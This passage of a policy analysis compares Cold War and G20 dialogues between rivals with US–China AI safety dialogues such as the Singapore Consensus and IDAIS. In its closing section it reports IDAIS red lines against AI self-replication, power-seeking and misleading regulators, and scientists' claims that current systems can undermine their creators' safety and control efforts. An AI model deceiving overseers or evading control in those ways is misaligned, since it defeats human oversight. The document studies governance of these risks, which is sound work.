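The task forces were probably the better invention. At a plenary in 1981, participants asked what had happened to détente, the easing of tension in the 1970s. Their answers concerned arms control and regional conflicts, so they set up a task force for each. Harold Saunders, a former American diplomat who co-chaired the regional group with the Soviet scholar Yevgeny Primakov, described its method in an interview published as Russian Peace and Democracy's *Harold Saunders (Dartmouth Group), 1992* (1992). When members discussed the war in Afghanistan,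 for example, they also studied how the two superpowers dealt with each other there. An annual plenary cannot study that relationship the way a group that keeps meeting on one problem can.

There is little evidence of results. After the seventh conference, in the early 1970s, the Soviet Union reportedly relaxed a tax on people who wanted to emigrate, at least for a time, and Cousins was convinced that it was responding to concerns raised by participants and student protesters. But Cousins was the organiser, and members of Congress were then threatening to withhold trade benefits over the same tax. The Kettering Foundation's more modest claim, that the talks helped keep communication open through the Berlin crisis and the Vietnam War, is easier to believe. The conferences could also influence policy through the people who attended. Several of the first American delegates, including George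 Kennan and Walt Rostow, soon took posts in the Kennedy administration.

Some Americans were suspicious of the conferences and found their privacy and foundation funding alarming. Dan Smoot's *The Invisible Government*, a polemic against the foreign-policy establishment, reprinted a press report that described who had picked the delegates and who had paid, though nothing in the report was scandalous.

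### Pugwash and its patron

The Pugwash conferences, which the organisers of IDAIS cite as a model, dealt more directly with the dangerous technology. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto, signed by Albert Einstein and others, that called on scientists to meet and discuss the nuclear danger. Within days Cyrus Eaton, a Cleveland industrialist, offered to pay for the meeting if it took place at his lodge in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Russell and his colleagues refused, hoping to meet in New Delhi with unconditional funding. The Suez crisis disrupted that plan, and the meeting took place in Pugwash in July 1957.

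*Patronage Impossible* (Sachse, 2020) describes what followed from that choice. A Continuing Committee based in London, with American, British and Soviet members, organised the conferences and decided their content. Eaton alone paid for the first two. His assistant Betty Royon and her staff typed up the papers and proceedings, nearly 1,000 pages at the second conference, and later sent the proceedings to heads of government. In 1959 the committee held a meeting at Baden, near Vienna, without Eaton's money or Royon's management. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, the chief organiser, judged it less effective, "probably because of the lack of proper organization", and the committee went back to Eaton for the next one.

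The scientists controlled the agenda, but they could not control who the public thought was in charge. Eaton gave interviews praising the Soviet Union, corresponded with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and publicised the reply. He also ran his own summer retreats under the same name as the conferences, and journalists rarely distinguished between them. The American members worried that they looked like "Eaton's puppets". The break came in September 1960, when Eaton told the press that the next conference would be in Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. The three Americans on the committee replied in print that nobody had explored an American venue, and that the Soviets had offered to host because every earlier conference had been in the West. From then on, Eaton could attend only as a guest, and Royon lost her role.

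According to Sachse, Khrushchev thought that having an American capitalist like Eaton pay the bills would help dispel the Western suspicion that Pugwash was a communist front. But Americans who already thought Eaton too fond of Moscow took his patronage as confirmation of that suspicion. In the experiments on peace plans, Israeli hawks reacted in much the same way to the name of their own dovish government.

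Dropping Eaton did not end the suspicion either. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Pugwash conferences* (1961), a study by the staff of its internal security subcommittee, ran to more than 130 pages. That June, Senator Thomas Dodd said on television that the Soviet scientists were all political tools and that Americans who met them were "deceived and misled", according to a letter from Eaton summarised in McMaster University's *BRACERS Record Detail for 117528*. In 1964 the subcommittee's staff examined Soviet attempts to influence the conferences' work on disarmament. When Rotblat and Pugwash won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, the conservative group Eagle Forum was still complaining about Eaton in *Perpetuating Pugwash Brainwash*.

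The critics were partly right. Soviet scientists could not travel or speak freely, and the Soviet members of the committee kept their leaders informed. But their closeness to power also made them worth talking to. Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb* contrasts Western scientists, who had less influence on policy than mass protest did, with Soviet scientists, some of whom could sway policy as long as they kept the leader's favour. In a country without independent protest, talking to a trusted scientist was one of the few ways to get an outside argument to the leadership.

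There is reasonable evidence that some arguments made at Pugwash conferences influenced governments. A literature review by the Urban Institute, an American research organisation, found relatively strong support for the view that Pugwash played a key part in enabling the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests and the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. Mikhail Gorbachev reportedly told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views on nuclear weapons. This does not show that the conferences caused the treaties, which governments negotiated for their own reasons, but the evidence of influence is much stronger for Pugwash than for Dartmouth.

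The test ban also produced the closest Cold War equivalent of the containment suspicion, as sceptics on each side thought that a safety measure favoured the other. When Khrushchev halted Soviet tests in March 1958, his own military and most scientists in the Soviet weapons programme feared that the halt would leave them behind the Americans, while the Eisenhower administration thought it was a propaganda ploy. The treaty still followed five years later, so suspicion of this kind does not necessarily prevent agreement.

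### The Treasury and the People's Bank

The G20's sustainable finance group is a relevant case because the US and Chinese governments both took part officially. In March 2021, Caixin's *China and U.S. to Lead G-20's Sustainable Finance Study Group* reported that the US Treasury and the People's Bank of China would co-chair the group, which works on how banks and investors can pay for action on climate change. The G20 soon made it a full working group. Under its terms of reference, quoted in JD Supra's *G20 Call for Global Common Framework to Finance Sustainable Development Goals*, the group was to develop "voluntary and inclusive options".

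The two co-chairs drew up the group's agenda with whichever country held the G20's annual presidency, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) supplied the secretariat, and any text needed the consent of the other members. The group therefore combined joint convening with administrative support from a neutral body, an arrangement that the usual contrast between joint convening and neutral hosting leaves out.

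The G20 Sustainable Finance Working Group worked quickly. G20 leaders endorsed its Sustainable Finance Roadmap in October 2021, according to UNDP's *G20 ministers endorsed the sustainable finance roadmap and the synthesis report* (2021). The group's *2022 G20 Sustainable Finance Report* (2022) set out a framework for financing the move away from polluting industries. In 2024 the group agreed on principles for banks' and companies' plans to make that move, along with advice on sustainability reporting and on paying for the protection of nature. All of these measures were voluntary, which helps explain why members could agree on them.

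The timing is relevant to AI because the co-chairmanship continued after the American chip ban of October 2022. According to testimony published by openparliament.ca, a witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the Treasury and the People's Bank still chaired the group during India's G20 presidency, which began that December. Chip controls and a jointly chaired technical group can therefore coexist, at least when the group's subject has nothing to do with chips.

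A change of president in Washington ended the arrangement. By July 2025 the United States had withdrawn as co-chair, the Daily Dispatch (2025) reported. Chatham House's *The world still urgently needs sustainable finance* (2025) attributes the wider American retreat to the Trump administration's opposition to climate work, which the administration was also trying to remove from the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. That explanation does not include a quarrel with China. In October the G20's *Chair's Summary* (2025) recorded that only "most members" supported the group's latest report and the Roadmap.

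The G20 finance ministers' meeting in North Carolina in September 2026, when the United States held the presidency, offers a rough comparison with hosting by one side. China blocked a joint text by objecting to four sections of the draft, including two on global trade imbalances. Axios (2026) reported that the United States instead issued a chair's statement noting that every member except China had agreed to the language. The statement drew public attention to China's isolation. The Global Times editorial comment *Why have the US' proposals stalled at the G20?* (2026) called the meeting a "one-man show" aimed at China. A co-chair from the People's Bank could have blocked such a chair's statement.

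The difference reflects the content of the texts as well as who chaired. Voluntary climate principles threatened nobody in Beijing, whereas a text on cheap exports did. In the same month, G20 energy ministers, also under an American chair, reached consensus on four outcomes, according to the Lowy Institute's *The G20 under Trump*. China can evidently accept a text from an American host when it does not object to the contents.

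### What carries over to AI

The table compares the four bodies, using the same six functions as before.

| Function | IIASA | Dartmouth | Pugwash, to 1960 | G20 group, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inviting | Directorate, choosing Soviet staff from Moscow's lists | Each side, for its own delegation | Continuing Committee | Each member sends its own officials |
| Setting the agenda | Council and directorate | Organisers on both sides | Continuing Committee | Co-chairs and the year's presidency |
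| Chairing | Soviet council chairman, American director | Co-chairs in later years | Continuing Committee | US Treasury and People's Bank of China |
| Paying | A third from each superpower, a third from the rest | American foundations on the American side | Chiefly Eaton | Member governments |
| Staffing the secretariat | Director's staff, with a Soviet deputy | Kettering Foundation | Largely Eaton's office | UNDP |
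| Approving the final text | Council, by consensus | No joint text | Participants | All members, by consensus |

In each case the rivals shared the chair, or the committee that did its work, more evenly than they shared the money and the staff. Only IIASA's founders made equal payment part of their agreement, and even there an American foundation filled a gap. The imbalance hurt Pugwash, because people noticed that Eaton paid and that his office did the typing, even though he had no say over the content.

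The most damaging attacks also came from the American side, even though suspicion had centered on the other side's motives. American senators investigated Pugwash, and American administrations withdrew from IIASA and the G20 group. Joint ownership gave Moscow and Beijing a say in how these bodies ran, but it did not prevent the United States from leaving. The pattern partly reflects what survives in print, since a Soviet critic could hardly publish an attack on a project that the Party had approved. It still gives some support to the Chinese experts who doubt that American commitments outlast an election.

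Two differences make AI harder than any of these cases. The first is that private companies build the most capable AI models, so even if a professor and a minister agree on a testing standard, they still need a company such as Anthropic or Zhipu to carry it out. Governments owned the nuclear weapons that the Pugwash scientists discussed, so a physicist could persuade the leader who controlled them. The sustainable finance group had a problem similar to AI's, because private banks hold most of the money, and it settled for voluntary principles. The second difference is that an AI company gives away more to competitors by describing its latest model's weaknesses than a bank does by publishing a climate plan.

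The other difference is supply. Western governments restricted computer exports to the Soviet bloc, but the Soviet Union could build and test warheads without American parts. Its weapons scientists feared that a test ban would freeze them in second place, but they could at least see that it would stop American tests too. A Chinese developer that depends on Nvidia chips has more reason to fear being stuck in second place, because the US government could tighten the supply during the talks.

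## What does a neutral host do for an AI risk dialogue?

A jointly convened dialogue is in trouble when one of its two conveners leaves, as the US government left IIASA and the G20 group. A neutral host can continue without one of the rivals and keep a place open for its return, which is probably the best reason to use one.

When a third party calls the meeting, neither Beijing nor Washington has to ask the other for talks, so neither looks anxious about falling behind. Participants can also defend the trip more easily at home. A Chinese engineer, for example, can more easily justify attending a conference in Singapore than accepting an invitation from the State Department. A host can also bring together people who would rarely meet otherwise. In May 2026, employees of OpenAI and of Huawei, which has been under US trade restrictions since 2019, contributed to the same document in Singapore.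 A neutral name on the document may help too, as Ross's arms-control experiment suggests.

### Advice to organisers

In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) advise people who organise or fund private talks between American and Chinese experts on catastrophic AI risk. They want both countries to see the talks as non-partisan, so they recommend funding from foundations with no strong tie to a political party and no reputation for being hawkish or dovish towards the other side. They also recommend a relatively neutral location, and suggest Singapore and Switzerland because each has fairly good relations with both countries.

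They also favoured inviting people from third countries. A wider group should make participants less likely to see the meeting as a contest between two powers, and it should look less controversial to outsiders. Participants should feel they are "co-creating" the result, even when the organisers bring their own proposals.

Guest and colleagues had little direct evidence. They looked for past meetings between rivals about a dangerous technology and chose Pugwash, the 1975 Asilomar conference on the hazards of genetic engineering, and a series of workshops on AI ethics that began in 2019. They acknowledged that their search was not systematic. They also read handbooks on Track 2 diplomacy, written mostly with violent conflicts in mind, and filled the gaps with their own judgement, though they noted that they had limited experience of AI safety dialogues. Their advice about money has the best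 support, because Cyrus Eaton's patronage clearly hurt Pugwash. But they also noted that some people shunned Pugwash as too friendly to communism and others as too hostile to it, so a less partisan funder would not have satisfied everyone.

Their advice stops short of full neutral hosting. A neutral venue and neutral funding do not settle who sets the agenda, and the wish for co-creation points towards joint ownership. They were unsure whether organisers should publish attendees' names, because meeting the other side might damage a participant's career. Singapore has since published the names and employers of about a hundred contributors to each of two meetings. The number of Chinese institutions listed rose from five in 2025 to about a dozen in 2026, so publicity does not seem to have deterred them. It may matter that the subject was technical and that people came as individuals.

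### How Singapore made its consensus

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities is the clearest case of a neutral host producing a text on AI risk. Singapore's government had brought scientists together once before, in December 2023, to draw up twelve questions about the future of AI. On April 26, 2025, it gathered more than 100 people from 11 countries for the one-day exchange on safety that led to the Consensus. Some 8,500 researchers were coming to the city around that time for a large machine-learning conference. In her *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI* (2025), the digital minister said the aim was to "co-create a roadmap" for safety research.

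The host had help with the agenda. Teo thanked a planning committee of eight for shaping the programme. Two of the eight, Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang, work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Five work in North America: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark, Dawn Song and Tegan Maharaj. Only Luke Ong works in Singapore. Bengio, Russell and Zhang are also conveners of IDAIS, so part of Singapore's authority as host came from people who already ran a joint dialogue.

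*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports that its committee prepared a consultation draft from the International AI Safety Report and a dozen or so other research agendas. Everyone at the conference received the draft and could comment in writing or in person. The drafters then revised it over several rounds, aiming to keep the points on which researchers broadly agreed. Nobody voted on the text or signed it. Contributors took part as individuals, so a name on the list does not mean that an employer or a government endorsed the result.

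The drafting was less balanced than the committee. None of the five writing coordinators came from a Chinese institution. Three came from North American institutes and two from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates the country's digital sector. The company and government agendas used in the draft came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British and American governments. A suspicious reader in Beijing could fairly call the first edition a Western draft that two eminent Chinese scientists had approved.

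Chinese contributors came from Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. No Chinese company took part. The American side included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and several universities, but nobody from a federal agency.

The text sorts research into three areas. Risk assessment covers ways to measure what a model can do and how much harm it might cause. Development covers ways to specify how a system should behave, build it accordingly and check the result. Control covers monitoring a system in use and intervening when something goes wrong. Song and colleagues also identify "areas of mutual interest", in which competitors lose little by sharing, and compare them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange.

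The Consensus leaves out policy research, so it doesn't discuss who may buy advanced chips or what one government should promise another. This surely made agreement easier, much as IIASA's founders avoided disputes by leaving out population. But it also means we can learn little from the agreement about how Chinese participants would react to a proposal that might slow China down.

### The second edition

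Teo said in February 2026 that the priorities were bound to be out of date as soon as they were published, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). Singapore held a second exchange that May. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) added a fourth area, societal resilience, on the grounds that prevention alone was failing to stop misuse. They also issued a companion report on AI agents, which compares the rules for agents in the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union.

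The changes in who did the work matter more for the containment suspicion.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee members | 8 | 14 |
| Based at Chinese institutions | 2 | 5 |
| Based at Singaporean institutions | 1 | 3 |
| Lead writers or coordinators from a Chinese institution | None | Two, from Concordia AI |
| Chinese companies among contributors | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei and RealAI |
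| Countries represented | 11 | 13 |

Andrew Yao joined the committee, which now included all four conveners of IDAIS. Concordia AI shared the secretariat with IMDA and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that Tegmark co-founded. These changes corrected the main weakness of the first edition, though by making the project more jointly owned. The second Consensus is best described as a text by Chinese and Western authors, with a neutral government calling for it, hosting the work and helping to staff it.

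It also went closer to sensitive subjects. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are a Chinese strength, and many in Beijing would see American pressure to restrict them as containment. Bengio and colleagues link such models to many cases of misuse and estimate that they trail the best closed models by three to 12 months. But they recommend measures that still let a developer publish a model, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data and testing before release how easily someone could retrain the model to do harm. Chinese companies could accept these measures without giving up their business.

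The 2026 text also makes a more awkward recommendation, for research on hardware mechanisms that would let companies or states prove they are keeping their commitments without revealing trade secrets. A chip with such a mechanism could also help Washington enforce its export controls. The same idea from an American official would probably meet a colder reception in Beijing than it did from a committee that included Yao and Xue.

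Follow-up has been modest so far. Minister Josephine Teo welcomed offers to fund research on the priorities and said that the UN Development Programme was helping to connect the meeting to the UN's new dialogue on AI (*Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, 2026). She presented the exchange to governments at that dialogue in July (*Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's Intervention at the Global Dialogue*). A funded project on which Chinese and American laboratories worked together would be better evidence than either edition of the text, because each side would have to show the other some of its work.

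### A report with a British sponsor

The International AI Safety Report, which provided much of the material for the Singapore Consensus, is run differently. Governments at the Bletchley summit agreed to support a scientific assessment of advanced AI, and the British government commissioned it. Bengio is the only chair and has final responsibility for the content. Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, provide the secretariat, and the British Crown holds the copyright.

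Other governments take part through an advisory panel to which each nominates one person. Panel members comment on drafts, and the writers decide what to do with the comments. Under the British government's rules (*International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, 2024), contributors should work towards consensus, and the text can note dissenting views where differences remain. China can therefore comment and may have its dissent noted, but it cannot veto the text. In the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), Bengio thanked Britain for agreeing that the scientists should have complete independence.

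China's nominee for that edition was Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Yao and Zhang served as senior advisers, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of the writers, and the Chinese developer Zhipu reviewed a draft. The American nominee, Saif Khan, came from the Commerce Department, which put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, the month the report appeared. No sponsor could have stopped a Chinese official from connecting the listing with the report.

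China nevertheless kept a nominee on the panel for the second edition, while the United States did not. The *International AI Safety Report* panel list still included a US Commerce Department lawyer in July 2025, but the United States was missing by February 2026, when Bengio, Clare and colleagues published *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Yao and Zhang again served as senior advisers, though no Chinese company appeared among the industry reviewers. China Daily covered the new edition respectfully and mentioned China's contribution.

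Chinese officials probably never saw Britain as neutral. Britain is an American ally, and its AI institute had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic jointly with its American counterpart, as Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* points out. At an event in Paris in February 2025, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister and ambassador to London, thanked Bengio for the "very, very long" document, according to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*. She had not finished the Chinese translation, which ran to more than 400 pages. Silicon UK's *International Tensions Surface At Paris AI Summit* reports that she also implied the name of China's own new body, which puts "development" alongside "safety", was a dig at the AI Safety Institute.

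Fu's teasing was sometimes pointed, but she did not call the report a tool of containment. Her more serious complaint, in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (2025), was that "some countries are trying to shut down collaborative platforms" just when the world needed them.

Later Chinese behaviour also suggests that Beijing found Britain acceptable as the sponsor of the report, a scientific survey that recommends no policies. A leading Chinese think tank cited the report in 2026. Zeng's work on the British panel does not seem to have hurt him at home, since he now leads AI safety work for the World Internet Conference, which is based in Beijing. He and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University co-led the conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), to which Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group and a research academy under China's industry ministry contributed.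 Nobody has tested whether Beijing would accept Britain as the host of talks about limits on AI.

### Why China prefers the UN

Chinese officials would choose the United Nations as host. They routinely say the UN should be the "main channel" for governing AI. Li Song, China's ambassador to the UN bodies in Vienna, used the phrase in April 2026 (Xinhua, *Envoy*, 2026), and his colleague Jia Guide repeated it in Geneva that July (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). They care about status as well as procedure. When the UN launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called for equal participation and equal decision-making (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting*, 2025).

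*The United Nations as the “Main Channel” for Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a paper by scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai, argues that AI governance is splintering among competing forums and that the UN has the most potential to connect them. A comment from Fudan in July described the UN as a more stable, open and representative place to talk, especially for developing countries. Few other hosts could offer China both an agenda that the United States did not write and an audience of states that China claims to speak for.

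The first full session of the Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired it and that all 193 member states had a seat. Organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions over six months of preparation. Governments most wanted help building their own AI capacity, while most other groups put safety first. Safe and trustworthy AI was one of four themes. A UN host may therefore ease China's suspicion of containment partly by changing the subject, because a meeting about access to AI threatens China much less than one about limits on its AI. People who organise dialogues because they fear a catastrophe may not consider that a success.

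The other difficulty is that the current American government distrusts the UN, the host that best answers Chinese suspicion. The United States opposed the UN effort in the Security Council the day before the launch in 2025, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. It sent a White House adviser to Geneva, which Tanner and colleagues describe as working-level participation. China is also hedging. In the same month, 29 countries signed the agreement to set up China's own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and participants in a Brookings discussion noted that none was Western.

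### Chips, alliances and the host's own interests

Critics of neutral hosting can fairly ask which neutral hosts are left. Singapore and Britain both signed the founding declaration of Pax Silica, the American-led grouping on supply chains for chips and AI, in December 2025, so neither is neutral on the issue that most feeds the suspicion of containment. The grouping had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026, after the European Union, Germany, the Netherlands and seven others joined in June.

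Singapore answers that it works with both sides. In 2025 Teo mentioned aligning Singapore's approach to AI governance with the United States and discussing AI safety in a policy dialogue with China. Better evidence came in May 2026, five months after Singapore joined Pax Silica, when more Chinese institutions took part in its safety exchange than before and Yao joined the committee. Chinese participants evidently did not require a host with no American ties. They may have cared more about whether the host would keep chip policy out of the discussions and let them help with the draft.

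A host also has its own aims. France inherited the series of summits that began at Bletchley and renamed its edition the AI Action Summit. President Emmanuel Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of private investment. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the organisers all but removed risk from the programme, and discussion of the new safety report took place in a back room. France wanted a different kind of meeting, and neither Washington nor Beijing had to demand the change.

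Singapore also has a commercial motive for hosting. Teo told the 2026 exchange that her country wants to be a leading AI hub and that safety is "a vital aspect of our value proposition". She admitted that Singapore cannot outspend its rivals, so it is trying to win business by being trusted. This motive is not necessarily a drawback, because Singapore would lose that trust if either power caught it tilting the agenda. It also has reason to worry about how both powers behave. Teo listed over-dependence among her concerns, since small countries rely on AI systems that they neither control nor can fully inspect. That gives Singapore the kind of stake that makes a go-between credible in Kydd's trust model.

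Small states also argue that they have their own stake in the outcome. Singapore has convened the UN's Forum of Small States for more than 30 years, and the forum has 108 members, according to *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the United Nations Office* (2026). That should give a host some standing with Beijing.

### An agenda that nobody has to follow

The harder objection is that governments feel little obligation to an agenda they did not write. The US government could drop out of the safety report without breaking any promise, and neither government has to act on the research topics that a hundred scientists ranked in Singapore. When Trump and Xi wanted a channel for AI emergencies in September 2026, they turned to their own officials. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) describes that channel as an open line between Treasury Secretary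 Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, with no standing technical body behind it.

Defenders of neutral hosting reply that its purpose is more modest. Teo compares AI safety to aviation. Singapore's air traffic managers needed research, simulations and tests in different weather before they could decide how far behind an A380 the next plane should take off, and airlines then needed other countries to use compatible distances. A scientific exchange can do the early part of that work, and the official channel Yang describes has nobody to do it. Thomas Greminger, who runs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, also sets modest requirements. In *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), he argues that a shared sense of danger may be enough to bring the two powers into talks, and he supports a light global compact with common definitions of extreme risk and minimum safeguards.

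This is persuasive for research, where people can use a good idea without feeling bound by it, but less so for anything costly. Aviation authorities could order planes to keep their distance once the tests were done. By contrast, a researcher from Alibaba and one from Anthropic could agree on how to test a model before release at the exchange listed in IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* (2026) programme, but each would still have to persuade their employer to delay the release if the model failed.

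## How did Yao and Bengio share ownership of their dialogues?

Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, who helped plan Singapore's 2025 exchange, were already running IDAIS with Andrew Yao. IDAIS held its first meeting in October 2023 and its fifth in April 2026. Yao and Zhang work at Tsinghua University, Bengio at the Université de Montréal and Russell at the University of California, Berkeley. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu.

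No government convenes the IDAIS meetings. Two of the conveners work in China and two in the West, so formally IDAIS is a very clear case of joint convening, although its staff are less evenly divided.

### Four conveners and one office

The Safe AI Forum (SAIF), which runs the meetings, began in 2023 as a project of FAR.AI, an AI safety research group in Berkeley. FAR.AI was its fiscal sponsor, so the project operated under FAR.AI's charitable status until it had its own. FAR.AI announced the separation in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (May 2025), and its chief executive, Adam Gleave, joined SAIF's board in a personal capacity. SAIF is now an independent American non-profit.

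Fynn Heide, SAIF's executive director, had studied Chinese AI policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI and Chinese technology policy at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, according to FAR.AI's profile of him. He had a dialogue to run when he helped write the advice to organisers that Guest and colleagues published on October 31, 2023, the day the first IDAIS statement came out. That advice said participants should feel they were "co-creating" the result.

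The organisers have published some facts about who does what, but their accounts leave out several that a suspicious official would want to know.

| Function | What the organisers have published | Missing from their accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Inviting | The four conveners call the dialogue | Who chooses the guests |
| Setting the agenda | The main topics | Who proposes topics, and who can strike one |
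| Chairing | The four conveners lead the series | Who chairs each session |
| Paying | SAIF takes no money from corporate AI labs | The donors' names, and what local partners pay |
| Staffing the secretariat | SAIF | How much of the work local partners do |
| Approving the final text | Participants sign by name | Who writes the first draft, and whether a convener has a veto |

The last gap is the most important, because being a co-chair means little without the power to veto a statement. Yao and Zhang probably have that power, since all four conveners have signed every statement so far and a Chinese–Western statement without its Chinese conveners would be worth very little. But officials in Beijing have no public record showing whether either man has ever struck out a clause.

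In Beijing and Venice, the scientists agreed on a statement first and then presented it to officials or other policymakers who joined later. Those officials could hear the proposals without having to answer for them. Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) class IDAIS as Track 2 for similar reasons, though its separation from government was not quite complete. An executive of IMDA, Singapore's digital regulator, signed in Venice, and two employees of a Chinese government academy signed in Shanghai.

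### From Ditchley Park to London

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI summit at Bletchley. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), from Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), lists three partners, all Western: CHAI, FAR.AI, and the Ditchley Foundation. The foundation works for the renewal of "democratic societies, states and alliances", a description unlikely to have reassured a Chinese official.

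The Ditchley signatories wanted governments to register every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centres. Developers would have to satisfy regulators that a system would not cross agreed red lines, though the signatories did not say where those lines should be. If a system crossed one, its developer would have to shut it down at once, along with all its copies. The signatories also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

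That was the work of the second meeting, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) hosted with SAIF in March 2024. The signatories of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) agreed on five:

- An AI system should not copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and help.
- It should not act to gain undue power or influence.
- It should not substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
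- It should not be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or comparable harm.
- It should not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who took part, found "remarkable agreement" on these lines, according to Silicon UK. The proposals for enforcing them were more contentious. Countries would have to pass an international audit against global standards to keep their access to global markets. The signatories also wanted to prevent "the proliferation of the most dangerous technologies", and an American official could defend chip controls in almost the same words. A Western group that proposed shutting countries out of markets would probably have been accused of containment, but more than half of these signatories came from China. The Chinese signatories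 may have seen the clause as a restraint on American companies, which had the most capable models at the time.

In September 2024 the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, hosted the third meeting with SAIF in Venice. Participants worked on enforcement. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), they proposed that each country set up an authority to register models and respond to incidents, and that an international body coordinate these authorities.

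Developers would test their models against early-warning thresholds, which are levels of ability that suggest a red line is near. A model below the thresholds would need only limited testing. For a model above them, the developer would submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince other scientists that the design is safe. Independent auditors would check the developer's claims, and monitoring would continue after release. Because governments would be unwilling to trust each other's claims, the signatories also wanted research on ways to verify them, including mechanisms built into AI chips.

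Futurism found the statement relatively vague about what the risks were and how they might arise. In the passage most relevant to the containment suspicion, the signatories ask states to treat safety as a cooperative area "distinct from broader geostrategic competition". MacCarthy and Schonander later proposed a similar separation. A dozen people from China endorsed it here without having to accept chip controls, which the statement leaves out.

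The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, had two Chinese partners, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean. It dealt with loss of control, especially systems that deceive the people who build them. Earlier statements had described this mostly as a future danger, but the Shanghai signatories wrote that some existing systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They asked governments to require safety evaluations before release and monitoring afterwards. They also wanted verifiable global red lines, an international body to coordinate standards, and research on systems that are safe by design.

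SAIF and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held the fifth meeting at the Royal Society in London from April 17 to 19, 2026. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the statement in both languages. The signatories warned that terrorists, criminals and lone individuals would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, and that biological misuse would soon follow. They wrote that frontier systems could already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, which is uncomfortably close to the cyberattack line from Beijing. They wanted a legal compact, not just voluntary promises, under which models with dangerous cyber abilities would be tested before release and delayed where necessary. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate.

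The signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* allow a rough count of who joined the first four statements.

| Meeting | Local partner | Signatories | From China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Ditchley Foundation | 19 | 4 |
| Beijing, March 2024 | BAAI | 24 | 13 |
| Venice, September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | 32 | 12 |
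| Shanghai, July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory | 32 | 15 |

The Chinese share rose when the meeting was in China. Travel explains some of the increase, but the partners probably influenced the guest list too. Three people from BAAI signed in Beijing, and the president of the Berggruen Institute signed in Venice.

### What reached Chinese officials

The day after agreeing on the Beijing red lines, the scientists presented them to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". It does not name the officials, so outsiders cannot judge how senior they were, and expressing enthusiasm commits a host to very little.

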